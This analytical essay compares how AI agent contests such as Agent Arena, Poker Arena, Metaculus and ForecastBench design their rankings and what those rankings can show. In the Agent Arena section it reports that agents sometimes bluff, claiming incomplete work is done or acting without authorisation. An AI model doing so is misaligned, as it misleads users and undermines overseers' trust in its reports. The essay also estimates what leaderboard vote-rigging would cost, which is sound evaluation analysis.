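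Copies of the Village could test this too. The organisers could stream all of them, mention the stream in only half of the agents' prompts, and keep the chat closed in every copy. They wouldn't have to lie to any of the agents, though some of the agents who weren't told about the stream might find it online or guess that people were watching.

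## Designs that combine a fixed set with public participation

Some organisers let the public take part while keeping control of the models. Arena chooses the models and lets the public supply the tasks. Poker Arena announced a controlled track alongside its open contest. The forecasting platform Metaculus enters its own bots in a tournament open to anyone.

### Random assignment in Agent Arena

Agent Arena assigns models at random, which spreads difficult users and impossible tasks about evenly across them. Unlike in its two-answer contests, Arena doesn't reveal the model's name in Agent Arena, even after the user gives feedback.

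Arena scores each model against a baseline, usually an equal mix of models:

effect of a model = average outcome with that model − average outcome over the baseline mix

If three models succeed at 60%, 50% and 40% of tasks, the baseline is 50% and their effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. Adding a model that succeeds at 70% raises the baseline to 55%. The new model's effect is +15, and the other three now have effects of +5, −5 and −15, although none of them has changed. The gaps between the three stay the same, so they are safer to quote than the effects.

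Arena doesn't always select every model equally often, so the estimator gives more weight to sessions whose model was less likely to be selected. It also gives more weight to recent sessions because new models keep joining, but this only partly corrects for late arrivals. A model that joined in November could not have received September's tasks, and if users have since started submitting harder tasks, the older models' records will still include some of the easier ones.

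An outcome can be any of several signals, and Arena averages the models' effects on them into one score. The score launched with five signals in June 2026, and Arena had changed most of them by November. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* gives dates for two of the changes.

| Signal at launch | What it measured | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last verdict on a task was approval or disapproval | Now called Task Completion |
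| Praise vs. complaint | Whether explicit praise outnumbered explicit complaints | No announced change |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after a correction | Since 30 September, covers every reply that Arena can judge |
| Bash recovery | How many commands the agent needed to recover from its own command-line error | Since 12 October, counts failures per command; now called Bash Reliability |
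| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist | No longer in the index |

The changes to steerability and bash recovery fixed the same flaw. Both signals had been calculated only from sessions in which something went wrong, and how often that happens depends on the model. Under the old steerability score, a model that made ten mistakes in 100 replies and fixed eight of them when the user objected would have scored 80%. A model that made two mistakes in 100 replies and fixed one would have scored 50%, even though it left fewer mistakes unfixed. Random assignment makes the models' sessions comparable overall, but not the subset with mistakes, because each model's behavior affects which sessions end up in it.

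Task Completion still has this weakness because it depends on which users click a button. Two models that each complete 600 of 1,000 tasks can therefore get different scores. Suppose 40% of the first model's users give a verdict, whether or not the task succeeded. It gets 240 approvals and 160 disapprovals, or a 60% success rate. The second model's satisfied users respond at the same rate, but it is charming enough that only 20% of its disappointed users click disapprove. It gets 240 approvals and 80 disapprovals, or 75%.

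### What random assignment doesn't fix

Users can also approve bad work. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present the result as complete, which it calls bluffing. Someone who doesn't check will probably click approve, so a convincing bluff can raise a model's score. In October, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index, which first compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions. It covers false claims of completion, actions the user didn't authorise and statements wrongly attributed to the user. The main index uses none of these as signals, so a model can do badly on them and still rank high in it.

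Replacing users with an automatic judge can introduce a new bias. Arena now uses a language model to decide whether a failed command was the agent's fault, and Arena's research found that such judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. That finding is about choosing between answers and may not apply to spotting command-line errors. Arena could check by having judges from several developers assess the same commands.

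The people who use Arena aren't a random sample of people who use agents. In one week in 2026, writing code made up 17.5% of tasks and looking things up made up 10.8%. A model that does well on this mix may do worse on a law firm's tasks. Arena now publishes separate indexes for coding, other work and chat, which helps readers who know what they need an agent for. The results in each category still come from people who chose to use the site.

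More data won't remove any of these biases. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 1,064,228 sessions and 69 models on 22 November, or about 15,400 sessions per model if evenly divided. With a success rate near 50%, the standard error of each model's rate would be only about 0.4 percentage points, so even a small bias could exceed the random error.

Organised voting is a more deliberate threat. A 2025 study of Chatbot Arena found that an attacker could often recognise an unnamed model from its answers, and could then move it up the ranking with a small share of the total votes. The attacks were simulated, so they don't show that anyone had rigged the real leaderboard.

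Hiding names and drawing models at random are still useful defences, because an attacker can't request the model they want to promote. Arena also waits for at least 1,000 votes before listing a model, and it publishes its ranking code and part of its data so that outsiders can look for suspicious patterns. A patient attacker who can recognise the model can still get past all of these measures.

Agent Arena should be harder to manipulate. Based on the November figures, an attacker would need about 640 false approvals to raise one model's success rate from 50% to 52%. With 69 models drawn equally often, the attacker would have to start about 44,000 sessions to get the target model that many times. But if only one session in ten had a verdict, about 64 approvals and 4,400 sessions would be enough. Recent sessions count for more, which would lower both numbers further, and the attacker could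 use the sessions with other models to mark down rivals.

Arena's software can also interfere with the assignment. Arena says that if a response is likely to fail and leave a session broken, the system may switch to a different model. This helps the user but complicates the experiment. If Arena credits the whole session to the first model, the second model's work can improve the first model's score. If Arena drops the session, the first model's record omits a likely failure. Medical trials usually handle this problem by analysing patients according to the treatment they were first assigned. Doing the same here would keep the groups comparable, but it would measure the effect of starting with a model, including any later switch. Arena needs to record every switch whichever method it uses.

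### The change of 18 November

Arena announced a new Agent Arena Index on 18 November 2026. It weights four signals equally and no longer includes tool hallucination. The published scale also changed. In August, Arena (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at +12.19% relative to the average model. In the new coding index, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487, and Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 1,380.

These numbers can't show how much better Fable 5.2 is than Opus 5, because the scale, signals, list of models and range of tasks all differ. Arena has promised to publish older scores recalculated with the new steerability and bash definitions, which would help. Continuing to publish the old index for a few months would be even better, because readers could see how much of a change in rank came from the new method.

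The design identifies which model does better with Arena's users, in Arena's harness and by Arena's signals. It provides little evidence about performance in other harnesses, and the harness can matter as much as the model. Arena plans to choose parts of the harness at random as well, and its estimator already allows for this. If it chooses them independently of the models, the public's sessions will gradually cover the combinations of model and harness that open contests mostly leave untested.

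### Two tracks at Poker Arena

Poker Arena opened on 3 June 2026 with a $50,000 prize pool. Its operator, dev.fun (2026), described two tracks in a press release. One was an open, livestreamed arena with tables of up to six agents. The other was a researcher track that "fixes the engine and underlying LLM, so builders compete on poker ..."

A track that requires every entrant to use the same model would isolate the harness, because one entry could beat another only through luck or through better prompts, tools and notes. The track couldn't show which model plays better poker unless dev.fun also ran the same entries with a second model.

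The published rules don't match the press release. In its guide for researchers, dev.fun fixes the game interface and the computing allowance but lets entrants use any model or none. Perhaps dev.fun changed the rules, or the press release described a different format. Under the guide's rules, a win on the researcher track could come from the model, the harness or ordinary poker software.

Apart from this, the ladder is well designed for comparing agents. Two bots play each deck twice and swap seats in between, so getting the better cards first gives neither an advantage. A bot that wins 80 chips with the better cards and loses 50 with the worse ones finishes 30 ahead. House bots fill in when no opponent is free, but they don't appear in the ranking. The ranking uses TrueSkill, which estimates each bot's skill and how uncertain that estimate is, and dev.fun subtracts a margin for the uncertainty.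 A bot rated 30 with a margin of 9 ranks below one rated 25 with a margin of 2.

A bot must play 20,000 hands before it can win a prize, and a replacement starts from zero. Each user can run only one bot at a time. These rules make it slow to keep submitting variants until one wins by luck. They also make it harder to enter a team of helpers, as Southampton did in the prisoner's dilemma tournament, if dev.fun can tell when several accounts belong to one person.

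The matches against a fixed opponent have weaker protection against luck. dev.fun runs a paid version in which entrants play 1,000 hands against a reference bot for about $3, as often as they like, and only their best run counts. If the standard deviation of a bot's results is 100 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands, which is plausible for no-limit hold'em, the standard error over 1,000 hands is about 32 big blinds per 100 hands. A bot equal to the reference bot could pay about $60 for 20 runs and expect its best run to show a win rate of about 59 big blinds per 100 hands. This is the same selection effect as with twenty equal entries, but here the rules openly allow it.

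A free version uses a fixed panel of opponents. It lasted 500 hands in the first season and 5,000 in the second, which cuts the standard error from 45 to 14 under the same assumption. Another format on the researcher track periodically replaces the opponent with the current top agent. This keeps the challenge difficult, but two scores are comparable only if both entrants faced the same opponent.

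### What Poker Arena has published

The press release came out on 18 June, before the final against the professional player Tom Dwan, and gives no final standings. In it, dev.fun reports more than 30,000 registered agents and 1.2 million hands in the first week. Even if every table had six players, that would average only about 240 hands per agent. With the same standard deviation as before, the standard error for a typical agent would be about 65 big blinds per 100 hands, which is far too large to rank most of the field.

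The company also says that Poker Arena is "already suggesting" that the next breakthrough agent could come from a developer with no institution behind them. The press release contains no comparison of hobbyists' and laboratories' agents to support this. Such a comparison would require a list of who built each agent and enough poker hands played by each group's agents.

The sample data that dev.fun has released to competitors is more useful. It covers about 41,000 decisions over 2,600 hands by 39 bots, and dev.fun says full datasets are public. Each decision comes with a written reason, which the company treats as a record of the agent's reasoning. But the researcher track requires a specific reason for every action, even from a hand-written Python bot, so a programmer can satisfy the rule with a sentence that played no part in the decision. Anyone studying these records should first check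 whether changing the stated reason changes what the agent does.

The results of two tracks can be compared only if some of the same agents play in both, under the same conditions. Poker Arena's tracks differ in the number of players at the table, the opponents and probably the entrants, so nobody could say why if the best open agent won twice as much as the best researcher entry.

### Reference agents at Metaculus

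Metaculus runs open forecasting tournaments for bots and enters a fixed set of its own. The bots estimate the probability of events such as OpenAI filing for a stock market listing by a certain date. From January to April 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. Outsiders entered 111 of the bots, and Metaculus ran the other 62 as reference agents, using the same prompt with different models.

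The prompt gives the model the question, background information and a summary of recent news. The model has to state how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how the answer could turn out to be no or yes, before giving a probability. The prompt's wording has stayed much the same since 2024, with small updates for other types of question.

Metaculus can use these bots to compare models because they share a prompt and answer mostly the same questions. Metaculus scores each forecast by how much better it was than the other bots' forecasts on the same question. Among the reference agents, GPT-5.1 came first with an average score of 11.3, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 8.9. Their 95% intervals, 7.2 to 15.5 and 6.4 to 11.5, overlap considerably, so their order is uncertain.

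The rankings of the reference agents also show how much outsiders can add. In 2024, Metaculus bots finished 4th in one tournament and 6th in the next. In the first half of 2025, they came 1st and then 2nd, but that autumn their best rank was 10th. In spring 2026, for the first time, none made the top ten, and only the GPT-5.1 bot reached the top 20.

The bot that uses OpenAI's o3 is an especially good reference point. It came second overall in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 it was still fourth among Metaculus's own bots, but it finished outside the top 20 overall. The most likely explanation is that the outside bots had improved, although the questions had changed and the prompt may have changed slightly. Without a reference agent that stayed in the contest, it would be difficult to tell whether the field had become stronger or the questions were just different.

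How the outsiders improved is less clear. The winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several kinds of news and web search at once and combines repeated forecasts, according to its maker. Metaculus includes this description but declines to attribute the win to any of these features. The bot in 11th place, nostreambot, combines several frontier models and has public code. Running that code with GPT-5.1 alone and comparing the results with those of the Metaculus bot that uses GPT-5.1 would show how much nostreambot's harness adds, at least with that model.

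Surveys of bot makers provide weaker evidence. In mid-2025, Metaculus concluded from its simple bots' success that models mattered more than prompts. A few months later, Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concluded that the harness makes a much larger difference once everyone has a frontier model. Both may be right, because the harness explains more of the variation when the models are similar. But the survey had only 39 respondents, and 29 of them had won prizes.

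Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* analyses the next survey, which covers 48 bots from the spring tournament, and reports a correlation of 0.26 between using a GPT-5 model and doing well. This is below the roughly 0.28 needed for statistical significance at the 5% level with 48 bots, and allowing for the many features in the survey would raise that threshold. The models are also self-reported, and nobody has checked them.

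Metaculus had ten professional forecasters answer 99 of the questions the bots answered and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The combined forecast of a team of top bots scored 1.25 points below the professionals' combined forecast, compared with 20 points below in the second quarter of 2025. The 95% interval runs from 4.87 below to 2.37 above, so the professionals may still be slightly better. Individually, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot.

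### ForecastBench's two rankings

ForecastBench, a similar test, ranks its fixed set and its outside entries separately. Entries in the tournament ranking may use tools, extra information, fine-tuning and several models at once, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Models in the baseline ranking get less help. Half of the questions come from prediction markets, and the baseline ranking includes only forecasts made without the market price, which is itself a strong forecast.

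In July 2026, an outside system from the company Cassi AI led the tournament ranking among AI systems. The institute couldn't statistically distinguish this system, or entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, from superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. This doesn't show that the systems are as good as superforecasters. The superforecasters also made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for that difference.

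A trivial reference agent makes the market results easier to interpret. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what an entry would score by submitting the market price it had been shown. ForecastBench's index is based on squared error, and always answering 50% scores about 50. Copying the price would score 70.9, compared with 76.6 for Cassi's system and 75.6 for the superforecasters. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after allowing for the number of tests.

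The institute also runs a controlled comparison in which its own models answer identical questions with and without the market price. The median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. That difference of almost 17 points is about twice the gap between Cassi's system and the median model that had the price. Comparing Cassi's score with those of models that hadn't seen the price would therefore credit its developers with much of the improvement that came from having the price.

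The benchmark also shares Agent Arena's moving-baseline problem. The superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their predictions hadn't changed since 2024. Dominus attributes the fall to a rise in the number ForecastBench uses to convert errors into the index, which increased as the question pool became harder. The two rankings also adjust for difficulty differently, so subtracting a baseline score from a tournament score wouldn't give the value of a harness.

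The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline ranking. This would make it harder to compare models, because the tournament ranking mixes the effects of models, harnesses and information. The institute could keep most of the benefit by continuing to enter its own models in the tournament with a published prompt, as Metaculus does.

### Which records each design needs

Organisers need to record what ran and who influenced it in every design. When they accept outside entries, they may have to rely on entrants to name the model truthfully, unless they use one of the identity checks described earlier. Records of human messages matter most where agents share an environment, because one message can spread to several agents. This is much less likely with forecasting bots that answer separately.

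| | Random assignment (Agent Arena) | Parallel tracks (Poker Arena) | Reference agents (Metaculus, ForecastBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is better? | Good evidence for this site's users and harness | Only if the controlled track runs the same entries with at least two models | Good evidence for the reference agents, weak for outside entries |
| How good is the best agent anyone can build? | No evidence, because outsiders can't enter agents | Good evidence from the open track, after enough hands | Good evidence, with a yardstick for how much outsiders add |
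| How does a mixed population behave? | Only how one person works with one agent | Some evidence from the open track | Little, because the bots hardly interact |
| Model version to record | The model in every session, including any switch | The fixed model, and what each open entrant reports | The exact version for reference agents, and what outsiders report |
| Harness to record | Version, settings and date of each change | Every submitted bundle | The shared prompt and news source, and outsiders' code if available |
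| Operator to record | An anonymous code for each user, to detect organised voting | The owner of each agent, to detect teams | The person or team behind each bot |
| Human messages to record | The whole conversation, including corrections and verdicts | Any advice from owners during play | Any manual change to a forecast or bot during the season |
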